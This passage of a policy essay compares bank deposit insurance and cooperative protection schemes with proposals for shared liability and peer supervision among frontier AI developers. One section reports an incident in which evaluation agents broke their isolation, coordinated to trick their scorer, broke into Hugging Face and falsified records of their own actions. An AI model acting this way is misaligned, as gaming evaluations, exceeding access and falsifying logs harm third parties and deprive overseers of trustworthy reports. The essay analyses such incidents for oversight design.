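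Rhode Island had time to learn from both cases. Its legislature considered requiring federal insurance after 1985 but did not pass the measure. In November 1990 the president of Heritage Loan and Investment disappeared, and about $13 million was missing. The insurer had enough money to cover that loss, but several larger members were also in poor condition, and frightened depositors began withdrawing their money from them. A new governor closed 45 institutions on 1 January 1991, his first day in office. The state borrowed several hundred million dollars to repay depositors and later recovered much of it by selling assets and suing those it held responsible.

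These cases fit the conclusion of *Deposit Insurance* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) that insuring banks' debts has usually made banking systems riskier, and that the rare exceptions succeeded because of how they were designed.

### Control, exposure and size

The successes and failures differed in how much members stood to lose. A failure could cost an Indiana branch a fifth of its capital, while an executive on the board of the Rhode Island insurer risked little more than his institution's contribution and might one day want leniency himself. Peer control cannot explain the different outcomes, because members controlled the insurer in Rhode Island at least as firmly as in Indiana.

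Members also need the power to intervene while a bank is still solvent. New York's commissioners could act only after a bank became insolvent or broke the law, and by then much of the money was gone. Indiana's board could remove a cashier over bad loans before they caused the bank to fail.

The size of the largest member also matters. Golembe and Warburton observe that Indiana's risk was never concentrated in one or a few branches. Home State could exhaust Ohio's fund by itself, and a member of that size is also hard to confront, since closing it may ruin the insurer. The modern insurers were also weaker because careful institutions could leave for federal insurance. Those that stayed were more likely to be ones that could not meet the federal rules or did not want to.

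The large exposure that gave Indiana's bankers a good reason to watch one another also meant that a shock to several branches at once could have destroyed the whole system. If every Indiana branch had been average, and creditors had recovered nothing from the failed banks' assets, one failure would have taken 20 percent of each survivor's capital. Two simultaneous failures would have taken 44 percent, three would have taken 72 percent, and four would have bankrupted the rest. On the same assumptions, Ohio's branches, with their 5 percent exposure, could have absorbed twelve simultaneous failures.

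Indiana's board seems to have understood the danger. In May 1836, a year before the panic, it advised all branches to prepare to cut their lending to twice their capital. It relaxed the limit in November and restored it the following spring. When the Fort Wayne branch was slow to comply, the board demanded an explanation from the branch's cashier, Hugh McCulloch, who later became the first federal Comptroller of the Currency.

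## Mutual liability among AI developers

Indiana's bankers had a reason to watch one another, because one branch's failure could cost each of the others a fifth of its capital. AI developers have no comparable stake in their rivals' safety. If one company's model helped somebody shut down a power grid, the other companies might face angrier politicians, but they would not owe the damages and might gain customers.

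### Friedman's proposal

No AI developer could pay for a sufficiently large disaster. Friedman (2025) illustrates the possible scale in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A developer liable for that much is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages in full. Its victims bear the rest, so it has too little financial reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

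Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when a frontier AI developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers pay the rest. He borrows the idea from state guaranty funds, through which American insurers cover claims against an insolvent competitor. In the basic version, the other developers owe nothing until the responsible one has paid all it can, and they then split the remainder in proportion to their riskiness.

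A formula would estimate a developer's riskiness from inputs such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products. Friedman compares this to how the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, calculates what banks owe it. But the FDIC also uses examiners' ratings of how well each bank is run, whereas Friedman's examples mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before. To reward care, the formula would need an auditor's grade for each developer's safety practices.

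Suppose six developers can each pay $40 billion, and one of them causes a $125 billion loss, the size of Hurricane Katrina's. That developer pays $40 billion, and the other five split the remaining $85 billion, paying $17 billion each. If one of the five has twice the riskiness score of the other four, it pays about $28 billion and they pay about $14 billion each.

### Six developers and a trillion-dollar disaster

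Suppose one of the six firms causes $1 trillion of harm. It can cover 4 percent of that alone. All six together have $240 billion, which covers 24 percent. The riskiness formula makes no difference here, because every firm pays everything it can.

If each firm has a 1 percent chance a year of causing such a disaster, a firm that answers only for itself has an expected bill of $0.4 billion a year. Under shared liability it also pays when any of the other five fails, and its expected bill rises to about $2.4 billion. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because two disasters could fall in the same year and a firm can lose its $40 billion only once.)

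A firm that halves its own risk saves about $0.2 billion a year with or without shared liability, because if it causes the disaster it loses its whole $40 billion either way. Shared liability does give it a financial interest in its rivals' safety, because halving one rival's risk then saves it about $0.2 billion a year instead of nothing.

The last column of the table shows a milder version, in which no firm pays more than $8 billion for a rival's disaster. That is a fifth of the paying firm's means, about the same exposure as an Indiana branch had.

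| | Each firm liable only for itself | Shared liability, no cap | Shared liability, $8 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for victims of a $1 trillion disaster | $40 billion (4%) | $240 billion (24%) | $80 billion (8%) |
| A firm's expected yearly bill | $0.4 billion | about $2.4 billion | about $0.8 billion |
| Yearly saving from halving its own risk | $0.2 billion | about $0.2 billion | about $0.2 billion |
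| Yearly saving from halving one rival's risk | nothing | about $0.2 billion | about $0.04 billion |

Halving one firm's risk prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year. A firm liable only for its own harm would spend at most $0.2 billion on this. If all six firms shared liability without a cap, they would together save about $1.2 billion, so the other five would have good reason to press a careless firm to improve, or even pay it to do so. Each firm might prefer to leave this to the others, but that is less of a problem with only six firms and such high stakes. Even with the cap, halving one rival's risk would save a firm $40 million a year, far more than the cost of the seven specialists needed for regular METR-style investigations of six companies.

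The capped version is also more credible. Without a cap, a single disaster would bankrupt all six developers. A government that depended on their models might bail them out, and developers that expected a bailout would have less reason to monitor one another. Unlimited liability would also give a large parent company a reason to move its AI business into a subsidiary with few assets, so the law would need to set a minimum level of capital or make the parent liable.

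Real developers differ more than the six in the example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, more than three times the assumed figure, but its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. After a disaster, suppliers could compete with victims for the company's remaining money. Google could pay more than most of its rivals, so it would have the most to lose by joining, like the richest farmer in a village cooperative.

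### Moral hazard and the power to intervene

Shared liability could make developers more careless if they expected their rivals to pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is the exhaustion rule, under which rivals pay only after the responsible firm has paid all it can, so that its entire ability to pay works like an insurance deductible. The example supports this, since a firm under the rule saves almost as much by taking care as it would without shared liability. If rivals instead began to pay once the responsible firm had lost $20 billion, halving its own risk would save it only $0.1 billion a year.

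Friedman nevertheless has doubts about exhaustion as a trigger. It could destroy a firm that was close to a safety breakthrough, and less scrupulous competitors, including foreign ones, might acquire its staff and technology. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of the firm's capacity or a decision by a public authority. These would create moral hazard, which could be limited by treating the rivals' payments as loans to the responsible firm and by cutting off its access to government grants.

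He also argues that judgment-proof firms already create moral hazard at the public's expense. Shared liability moves that cost to rival developers, who have more reason to restrain a competitor the more reckless they think it has become.

They would also need the power to do so, as Weber found of the early American bank schemes. Friedman's proposal supplies mainly the incentive. He expects firms to negotiate the rest, for example by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits or sharing tools that detect dangerous model behaviour. But a careless developer could decline to sign. Its rivals would then be liable for a company whose training records they could not see, and would have no equivalent of the Indiana board's power to close a branch. A law imposing this liability would therefore have to give them, or an auditor acting for them, a right to inspect.

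### Shipowners and nuclear operators

Developers could also share losses by contract, without waiting for a law. Friedman (2025) points out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many of the largest US law firms insure one another through mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders), even though they compete and could buy commercial cover.

Shipowners have insured one another against liability since 1855. A British law passed the year before had exposed them to large claims for injuries and damage to other people's property, which ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. According to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), the 12 clubs in today's International Group cover more than 90 percent of the world's large commercial ships. A member's club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and all 12 clubs share the cost above that. For 2025–26 the clubs jointly bought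 reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for claims of up to $3.1 billion. If a claim exceeds that, members can owe further contributions, up to a total of about $9 billion.

A shipowners' mutual insurance club can raise a careless member's fees or refuse to cover it. Many countries require ships to carry liability insurance, so an owner who loses it may be unable to trade. An AI developer that left a mutual could keep selling its models unless customers or the law required cover.

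Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and hiring. Each pool would pay claims of up to $50 million itself, and the pools would share claims between $50 million and $500 million. Pools of that size are better suited to claims over biased hiring software than to a disaster caused by a frontier model. Even the shipowners' $9 billion would cover less than 1 percent of the loss in the six-firm example.

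The American nuclear industry comes closer to what Friedman has in mind. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes a further payment, called a retrospective premium. The current limit, set in 2023, is about $158 million per reactor for each accident, of which no more than about $25 million is due in any year. With roughly 95 reactors in the country, these premiums could raise about $15 billion. In return, the act caps the industry's total liability at the sum of the insurance and the premiums, and leaves Congress to deal with any costs beyond that.

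*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) states that the government provides the layer of nuclear liability coverage above private insurance. For large commercial reactors, the operators themselves provide that layer, so the nuclear case is a better precedent for mutual liability than Thomas implies.

The premiums' effect on safety is less clear. A post on the blog aashishreddy says they give every operator a stake in the others' practices and were part of the reason for founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. But the institute dates from 1979, when the maximum premium was only $5 million per reactor. The accident at Three Mile Island that year had just turned much of the public against nuclear power, and operators probably feared losing their industry more than paying the premium. No accident has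 yet been costly enough to trigger the premiums.

AI developers share that fear to some extent. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt the whole industry, but that each firm would rather let the others pay to prevent it. He thinks a mutual could solve this by setting standards, funding safety research and charging members according to their risk and level of activity. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI risks, though he did the underlying research before joining it and without its money.

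*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026), written a week before the White House accord, proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would also review incidents at member companies. The mutual could make cover conditional on an inspection, which would give it the power over members that Friedman's proposal lacks.

The largest companies may not want to join a mutual. Google and Microsoft already use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. Captives can't support peer enforcement, because nobody outside the company has money at stake. If the richest developers insured themselves, a voluntary mutual would be left with the weaker ones, much as Ohio's and Maryland's deposit insurers lost careful institutions to federal insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, proposes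 barring pure captives for this reason.

### Can insurers price AI risk?

Developers would need a mutual less if they could buy enough ordinary insurance, but many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. Afroze reports that W.R. Berkley added an "absolute" exclusion to several kinds of corporate policy for claims arising from the use or development of AI, and that AIG and Great American also sought exclusions. In August, more insurers were preparing to follow, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked theirs, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

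Frontier developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company thought even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

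Insurers normally set premiums from past losses. Afroze points out that AI systems have a short history that quickly goes out of date, and that few insurers can judge how safe a system is. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages developers to be safer.

Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss history and that an AI model, unlike a reactor, is cheap to stress-test. His best evidence is from nuclear power. By the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. He also thinks crude premiums would help, since even a premium based only on a company's size and activity makes rapid expansion more expensive.

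The nuclear figure shows that insurers can sometimes judge a rare danger better than officials can. But reactors change little over decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. Insurers have struggled with computer security because it also changes quickly. Thomas notes that for decades they did little to reduce their clients' risk, and that their recent success came mostly from requiring basic precautions such as prompt software updates. An AI insurer could probably enforce basic precautions long before it could price the risk of a catastrophe.

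Mutual liability with retrospective premiums avoids part of the problem, because members pay only after a disaster and nobody has to estimate its cost in advance. Members still have to agree on how to divide the bill, but an error in the formula would be unfair to some of them without leaving the pool short of money.

### Losses that no pool can cover

The six firms' $240 billion would cover 1.5 percent of the damage from a disaster on the scale of the pandemic. Several proposals would add money from outside the industry. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for smaller losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments from a developer but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

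Victims would receive more under either plan, but the effect on developers' care would depend on what they paid for the protection. Cheap federal reinsurance could make them less careful.

Damages also cannot undo deaths, and nobody would collect them after a disaster that destroyed society. Thomas objects that the harm might be irreversible by the time a court had established what went wrong. Ramakrishnan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about liability law in general, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate dangers before harm occurs.

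Friedman could answer that shared liability also works before a disaster, because firms that might have to pay for a rival's failure have a reason to inspect that rival. This holds for disasters the firms expect to survive, but a firm has no reason to fear liability for a disaster that would destroy it, so the incentive disappears in the worst cases.

Trout (2024) proposes to charge developers in advance instead. The government would indemnify them against uninsurable losses and require them to pay a fee based on their risk. It would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Developers would therefore pay every year, even for the risk of disasters that would leave nobody to sue them. However, the fees would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates, and the scheme needs a government agency at its centre.

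Developers' models may also fail together, because they are trained on overlapping data with similar methods, and one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Pooling helps only if some members are still solvent when another fails. If three of the six firms each caused $1 trillion of harm at once, the same $240 billion would cover only 8 percent of the total. If all six did, the pool would add nothing, because each firm would be spending its money on its own victims. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo otherwise favourable to insurance, lists correlated shocks among the gaps insurance leaves.

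Shared liability gives developers a reason to warn one another about common flaws, which they already do to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum. However, if they all adopted the same safety tools, they might all miss the same problems. A liability pool would be safer if its auditors checked how much its members depended on the same methods.

### Whether anyone would be liable in the first place

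Rivals owe nothing under Friedman's scheme until a court finds the first developer liable, and he accepts that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely did so. If victims won only a quarter of such cases, the expected bill in the example would fall from about $2.4 billion to $0.6 billion, and the saving from halving a rival's risk would fall from $0.2 billion to $0.05 billion.

American law leaves much doubt on this point. Victims usually have to prove negligence or a defect, and the company holds the evidence. California's AI safety law of 2025 requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that it does not focus on liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophes, meaning victims would not have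 to prove fault. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a paper on the nuclear precedent, also favours strict liability but would cap it to keep the risk insurable. It argues that a cap would add little moral hazard, since a firm's solvency already limits what it pays.

Mutual liability could also make it harder to establish what went wrong after a disaster. Rivals want to find a developer's mistakes beforehand, but once the disaster has happened they would save billions if the court never heard about them. Trout describes a similar problem in computer security, where lawyers provided by insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. Strict liability would weaken this motive, because proof of a mistake would matter less to the verdict. A duty to report incidents promptly would also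 help.

### Private bargaining and public rules

Thomas prefers a self-regulatory organisation under government supervision. He thinks shared liability would recreate one through one-on-one bargaining between firms, without transparency or any role for the public. He also says shared liability does not address moral hazard unless firms build a complicated insurance system around it.

The point about moral hazard is weak, because the exhaustion rule needs no insurance system. The criticism of private bargaining is more serious. Developers that owed money for one another's disasters would want to limit their losses, and a deal to limit them might leave out harms that no court would hold them liable for. They would also have a strong reason to keep embarrassing audits quiet, as the German associations did.

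Friedman would reply that shared liability is compatible with other forms of regulation. A law could require firms to publish their safety agreements, or a supervised body could write the rules while shared liability gave its members a reason to enforce them. His plan already needs the state to impose the debts by statute and collect them through the courts. Among the meanings of "without a central regulator", his plan is closest to compelled membership.

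As of early December 2026, no AI developer is known to have accepted a binding duty to pay for a rival's failure. Neither the published terms of the White House accord nor the functions announced for SAFA include one. In the example, joining an uncapped scheme would cost each firm about $2 billion a year in expected payments, which helps explain why none has volunteered. Nuclear operators accepted such a duty in return for a limit on their total liability. AI developers might accept a similar bargain, but courts have not yet established how much liability they face, and a limit may not be worth much to them until that is clear.

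## Shared supervision and rescue

Under Friedman's proposal, rival developers would start paying only after one of them had caused a disaster and run out of money. German cooperative banks step in earlier, using a common fund to rescue a failing member before it becomes insolvent. Their national association, the BVR, runs this protection scheme, which dates from 1934. The BVR's *Combined Opportunity and Risk Report* lists 654 members at the end of 2025, 25 fewer than a year earlier because of mergers.

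The scheme also supervises its members, and the supervision gets stricter as a bank gets weaker.

### The German scheme, step by step

BVR's *Statut der Sicherungseinrichtung* (2026), which sets out the scheme's rules, requires every bank to sign forms that allow its state supervisors, its auditors and its data centre to tell the BVR anything that could matter to the scheme. A bank would therefore have to hide a problem from all of them to keep it from the BVR. The auditing associations must hand over their reports on request and warn the BVR at once about dangerous developments. The BVR can also order an audit itself.

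The BVR then puts each bank in one of nine classes, from A++ down to D, using eight key figures on its finances, earnings and risks. Most of the data comes from audited annual accounts. The class is confidential, and a bank may not mention it in its advertising.

A bank's class determines what it pays into the fund. The standard rate, for a bank in the middle class, is 0.04 percent a year of risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily. A bank in the best class pays 80 percent of that and a bank in the worst class 140 percent. With €1 billion of risk-weighted assets, the best bank would pay €320,000 and the worst €560,000. (The BVR can reduce or suspend these payments for banks that also pay into its statutory sister scheme.)

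The difference of €240,000 is too small to deter a bank from riskier lending by itself. If riskier lending brought in an extra half percentage point of interest on €1 billion of loans, the bank would earn €5 million more. The scheme therefore depends on someone noticing the riskier lending and stopping it.

Annual accounts arrive late, so the BVR also monitors the regulatory reports and risk data that banks submit during the year. It examines the largest banks even when nothing looks wrong. In 2025 its main concern was commercial property loans.

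The statute lists developments that can lead to a crisis, such as lending that grows faster than a bank's capital and staff, or new lines of business that nobody has analysed properly. The bank at Bad Salzungen that lent to football clubs would have matched several items on the list. When the BVR finds such a problem, it can require a restructuring plan. The bank must get the plan approved, carry it out and normally report on it every quarter.

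The BVR can also demand personnel changes at a bank. If the demand concerns the bank's top managers, a ten-member central committee must approve it by three-quarters of the votes cast. Six members come from member banks, two from auditing associations, one from the BVR and one from DZ BANK, the central institution. If all ten vote, any three can block the demand. The BVR cannot dismiss a manager itself, but a bank that refuses risks a higher contribution and, eventually, expulsion.

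The fund provides money late in the process, normally after a bank has used up its reserves as far as banking rules allow. It can give the bank guarantees, grants or loans, or buy a stake in it. The help comes with conditions, and the bank normally has up to 15 years to repay guarantees and grants out of its profits. The bank must also hand over, on request, any claims for damages against the people who caused the trouble. No bank has a legal right to a rescue, which should make managers less confident that one will come. In 2025 a "mid-single-digit number" of banks needed support.

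Many weak banks end up merging with a neighbour. To encourage this, the statute lets a bank that absorbs one under rescue keep its own lower contribution rate for six years. But according to the BVR's report, mergers are also the main reason a growing share of members could endanger the scheme simply because of their size.

### Rabobank and OP

The local Rabobanks in the Netherlands were more closely tied. Until the end of 2015, when there were 106 of them, they were separate cooperatives that guaranteed one another's debts. The Dutch central bank left much of their day-to-day supervision to their central institution, Rabobank Nederland. In January 2016 they all merged with it into one bank with one licence. Their mutual guarantee had already tied them so closely that independence was worth less to them than it would be to a German cooperative bank.

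Finland's OP group has kept its local banks legally separate, but the law makes them and their central cooperative liable for one another's debts. The central cooperative must support a member bank in danger, and it can issue binding instructions on risk. The group took this form in 1997, after a severe banking crisis. A few dozen cooperative banks thought the loss of autonomy too great and set up their own group.

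*Institutional Protection Schemes* (Haselmann, Krahnen and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Parliament, describes comparable powers among Austria's savings banks. Members need approval for their annual budgets, investment plans and board appointments.

Creditors of Finnish cooperative banks can rely on a legal duty to pay, while those in Germany depend on a committee's decision. In return for this stronger guarantee, the Finnish centre has far more control over local banks. AI developers would find it very hard to give competitors that much control, so a looser arrangement like Germany's is more realistic for them.

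### How well protection schemes have worked

The schemes claim that no customer has ever lost money through the failure of a member bank. Haselmann and colleagues call this a myth because taxpayers sometimes paid instead.

The researchers' main example is the German savings banks, whose scheme resembles the cooperatives'. Regional associations rate each savings bank green, yellow, red or deep red and tell the weaker ones what to change. Little about this monitoring is public, but the researchers think it has worked well for the local banks.

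Shared supervision and rescue did not work for the Landesbanken, the large regional banks that took in the savings banks' surplus deposits. When the European Commission ended their state guarantees, the Landesbanken turned to riskier investments for higher returns. After the 2008 financial crisis, five of them cost taxpayers about €50 billion, including €18 billion for WestLB. In the table that gives these figures, private banks cost taxpayers about €28 billion, including Commerzbank, which the table's printed total of €23.6 billion leaves out.

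Part of the problem was that the savings banks could decline to help. A rescue needed 75 percent of a committee's votes, and members could expect the state to step in if they waited. Haselmann and colleagues report that critics call this "blackmailing the government". Voting is also slow. After NordLB lost about half of its core capital in 2018, the parties took nearly five months to sign the basic terms of a rescue.

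The Landesbanken are an imperfect test of peer discipline, because state governments owned large parts of them and politicians had their own reasons to keep them going. The cooperative banks' central institution came through the same crisis without a state bailout. But the researchers' more general argument applies to cooperatives too. A network can absorb only as much loss as its members' capital allows, and members will not vote for a rescue that might cause their own banks to fail. The researchers recommend that the European Central Bank supervise each large network as if it were a single bank.

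The BVR has since tried to limit the danger from its own centre. From January 2026 its statute restricts how much money a member can have tied up in DZ BANK. Let *E* be a bank's own funds, *V* its claims on DZ BANK, *r* the capital it must hold as a share of risk-weighted assets, and *W* those assets. The bank is in the red category if

*E* − *V* ≤ *r* × *W*,

that is, if losing everything it had put into DZ BANK would leave it with no more than the legal minimum. It is yellow if it would have less than about one percentage point to spare, and green otherwise. A bank with own funds of €120 million, claims of €30 million, a requirement of 10 percent and assets of €850 million would have €90 million left and need €85 million, so it is yellow. Yellow and red banks may not add to their claims.

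The rule is lenient toward banks that were already in the red. They do not have to reduce their claims before 2030, and after that only if DZ BANK is weak and the fund looks too small. A bank that fails to reduce an excess of €10 million by the deadline would at first pay €75,000 a year.

### Poland, Cyprus, Austria and South Korea

The Polish credit unions, known as SKOK, supervised themselves until October 2012 through a National Association that they owned and whose leaders they elected. Parliament had voted in 2009 to give the job to the state's financial supervisor, but a constitutional challenge delayed the change for three years. State inspectors then found that 44 of the 55 credit unions needed recovery plans.

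The worst case was the credit union in Wołomin, near Warsaw. It had grown very fast and paid unusually high interest on deposits, while a fraud ring borrowed from it in the names of people who would never repay. Even the state took two years to appoint an administrator. Poland's deposit guarantee fund, which commercial banks largely finance, paid more than 2 billion zloty to Wołomin's depositors and more than 4 billion to those of all the failed credit unions. Commercial banks therefore paid most of the bill, though they had never had a say in supervising the credit unions. Fewer than half of the 55 credit unions are left.

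**Cyprus.** Until 2013, a state authority separate from the central bank supervised the Cypriot cooperative banks. It was also supposed to develop the cooperative movement, which gave it a reason to be lenient with the banks. The banks lent largely against collateral and guarantees, and gave too little weight to whether borrowers could repay. During the 2013 financial crisis, the state put €1.5 billion into the banks, took 99 percent ownership, merged 93 cooperatives into 18 and moved supervision to the central bank.

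That did not solve the problem, and by 2018 more than half of the loans were in arrears. The European Commission approved up to €3.5 billion of further support, and the state sold the healthy part of the business to Hellenic, a private bank, leaving no cooperative banking sector.

Austria's local Volksbanken owned a central institution, ÖVAG, that had expanded into eastern Europe, property and public finance. State supervisors oversaw ÖVAG. In November 2008 the government had to nationalise Kommunalkredit, a lender in which ÖVAG held a majority, and in 2009 it put €1 billion into ÖVAG itself. ÖVAG failed a European stress test in 2011 and lost more than €1 billion that year. In 2012 the state wrote off €700 million of its money, added €250 million and took a 43 percent stake.

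The local banks accepted liability for one another only after the losses, though doing so earlier might have helped more. In 2015 ÖVAG gave up its banking licence and became a company for winding down its remaining assets. The local banks merged into fewer than a dozen.

In South Korea, about 1,300 cooperatives called Saemaul Geumgo answered to the interior ministry instead of financial regulators. Their own federation inspected them, and their representatives elected its chairman. Many of the cooperatives had lent heavily to property developers. The share of loans in arrears rose from 3.6 percent at the end of 2022 to about 6 percent by June 2023.

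In July 2023 depositors began a run after hearing that one cooperative near Seoul would merge with a neighbour because of bad loans. Such a merger, done quietly, is the usual last step of a protection scheme. Deposits fell by more than 17 trillion won that month, or about 7 percent, before government promises calmed depositors. Prosecutors charged the federation's chairman with bribery in August. The cooperatives lost about 1.7 trillion won in 2024.

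| | Did the banks choose their supervisor? | Did weak banks carry on too long? | Did risk collect at the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes, until 2012 | Yes | No, mostly in individual credit unions |
| Cyprus | No, but the state body also promoted the banks | Yes, even after 2013 | Partly, through the central bank that the state took over |
| Austria | No, but local banks owned the central institution | Yes, from 2008 to 2012 | Yes |
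| South Korea | Largely, through the federation | Yes | Partly, because many cooperatives shared the same property risks |

Supervisors in all four countries showed forbearance, letting a weak bank carry on in the hope that it would recover. A supervisor elected by the banks has an obvious motive for this, but the unelected Cypriot and Austrian authorities did it too. Closing a bank exposes its losses immediately, while waiting might help it recover.

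The four cases also cannot show how often elected supervisors fail, because all four are failures. Bankers have a majority on the BVR's central committee, yet its scheme has lasted 90 years. The BVR has an advantage, because its own members pay the cost of delay, while in Poland outsiders paid much of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI developers had their own test of early warning in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills, with tens of thousands of AI agents working on separate tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, began looking for ways to trick the program that scored them, and broke into Hugging Face.

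OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked more than to steal the answers. They also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

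Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that nobody at OpenAI knew its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening. How long the company took to find out is less clear. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, a security vendor's blog post, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took several days to connect its agents to the attack. OpenAI told Reuters that the report had "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were.

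The table lists METR's dates next to the steps a German-style peer supervisor could have taken if it had been monitoring in real time.

| Date in 2026 | What was happening | What a supervisor could have done |
|---|---|---|
| From 26 June | Earlier activity that METR treats as a precursor | Put OpenAI in a worse risk class and monitor it more closely |
| 8 July | The message board started, and more than 50 agents joined within hours | Pause the evaluation until the agents were isolated again |
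| 10 July | Most messages were about tricking the scorer | Stop the evaluation and send in investigators |
| 11 July | About 700 agents joined the attack | Shut the agents down and warn Hugging Face |
| 12–13 July | Many agents stopped running, and activity fell | Secure the records and suspend the models involved |

The best chance to intervene came on 8 July, more than two days before the attack began. Agents that should have been isolated were talking to one another, and a supervisor did not need to understand the messages to know that something was wrong. Whether the agents were communicating was a yes-or-no question, like whether the head of the committee at Miel was still alive.

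A pause would also have been inexpensive. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping an evaluation for a day costs $100,000 and that an outside break-in does $50 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.2 percent. A supervisor can therefore accept many false alarms about an internal test, which no customer is waiting for. Stopping a commercial release would cost much more.

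No outside supervisor would have seen anything that week. The 2025 cross-tests gave rivals access only to released models, and a quarterly auditor would have missed the whole episode. A duty to report incidents would not have helped in time either, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. The BVR's approach is more promising because it collects data from auditors and data centres as well as from the bank. An AI federation could require alarms that automatically alerted the federation's staff whenever isolated agents made contact. These alarms would reveal little about a developer's research.

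A federation's staff would need authority to act within hours. The BVR gives a bank three months' notice before raising that bank's contribution as a penalty, and the BVR's committee members are unpaid volunteers who also run banks. That may be fast enough for bad loans, but for AI agents, developers would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause and let an official on duty order one. A committee would review the order afterwards. Otherwise, developers might be suspected of stopping a competitor's work for commercial reasons.

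The volume of material would be a problem even with good alarms. METR's team had about 1,300 very long records to review and relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable. Reading everything live would be even harder, so a supervisor would have to start with simple checks like the one for broken isolation.

Some of the later steps fit banks better than AI developers. A rescue fund protects a bank's own creditors, but the victim here was another company, which might have needed engineers more urgently than money. A forced merger would give a careless developer's models to a rival and leave fewer companies to supervise one another. Replacing managers has a closer equivalent, which is withdrawing a model. After the incident, OpenAI itself deactivated the main model involved and barred its researchers from using it.

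### Who controls an investigation?

OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, including the dates and the seven questions, and could redact anything that was not public. The investigation did not cover the attack's precursors in training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR's three researchers spent six days on site and could not run the main model themselves.

Readers complained about these terms in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because METR's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted something closer to the powers of American air accident investigators. This overstates METR's dependence. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing credits, OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps,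 and METR says the company removed nothing else of importance without the report noting it.

METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A BVR member cannot choose which questions its auditors ask, but an investigator who needs an invitation is under pressure to be lenient. Supervisors in the four banking cases had different reasons for leniency.

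The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that developers systematically log incidents like this one and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation. A federation could make that a condition of membership. The log would also give AI developers the figures they now lack for risk classes.

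### Mehta's early-warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), written before the break-in, proposes a fuller system modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The system covers AI that developers use internally, which is where the July incident happened. Mehta thinks current safety policies focus on one model at a time and miss dangers that build up across several companies, such as a jailbreak that works on all their models.

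One part of the system would get warnings to people who can act on them. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send reports to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to a working group on, for example, cyberattacks or loss of control. Each group would have a plan ready for steps like cutting a model off from the network, to deal with the delay that a committee causes. The groups would be independent of the companies whose reports they receive. Developers' staff could take turns serving on them but would have to stand aside in some cases.

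The other part sets safety requirements according to three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*,
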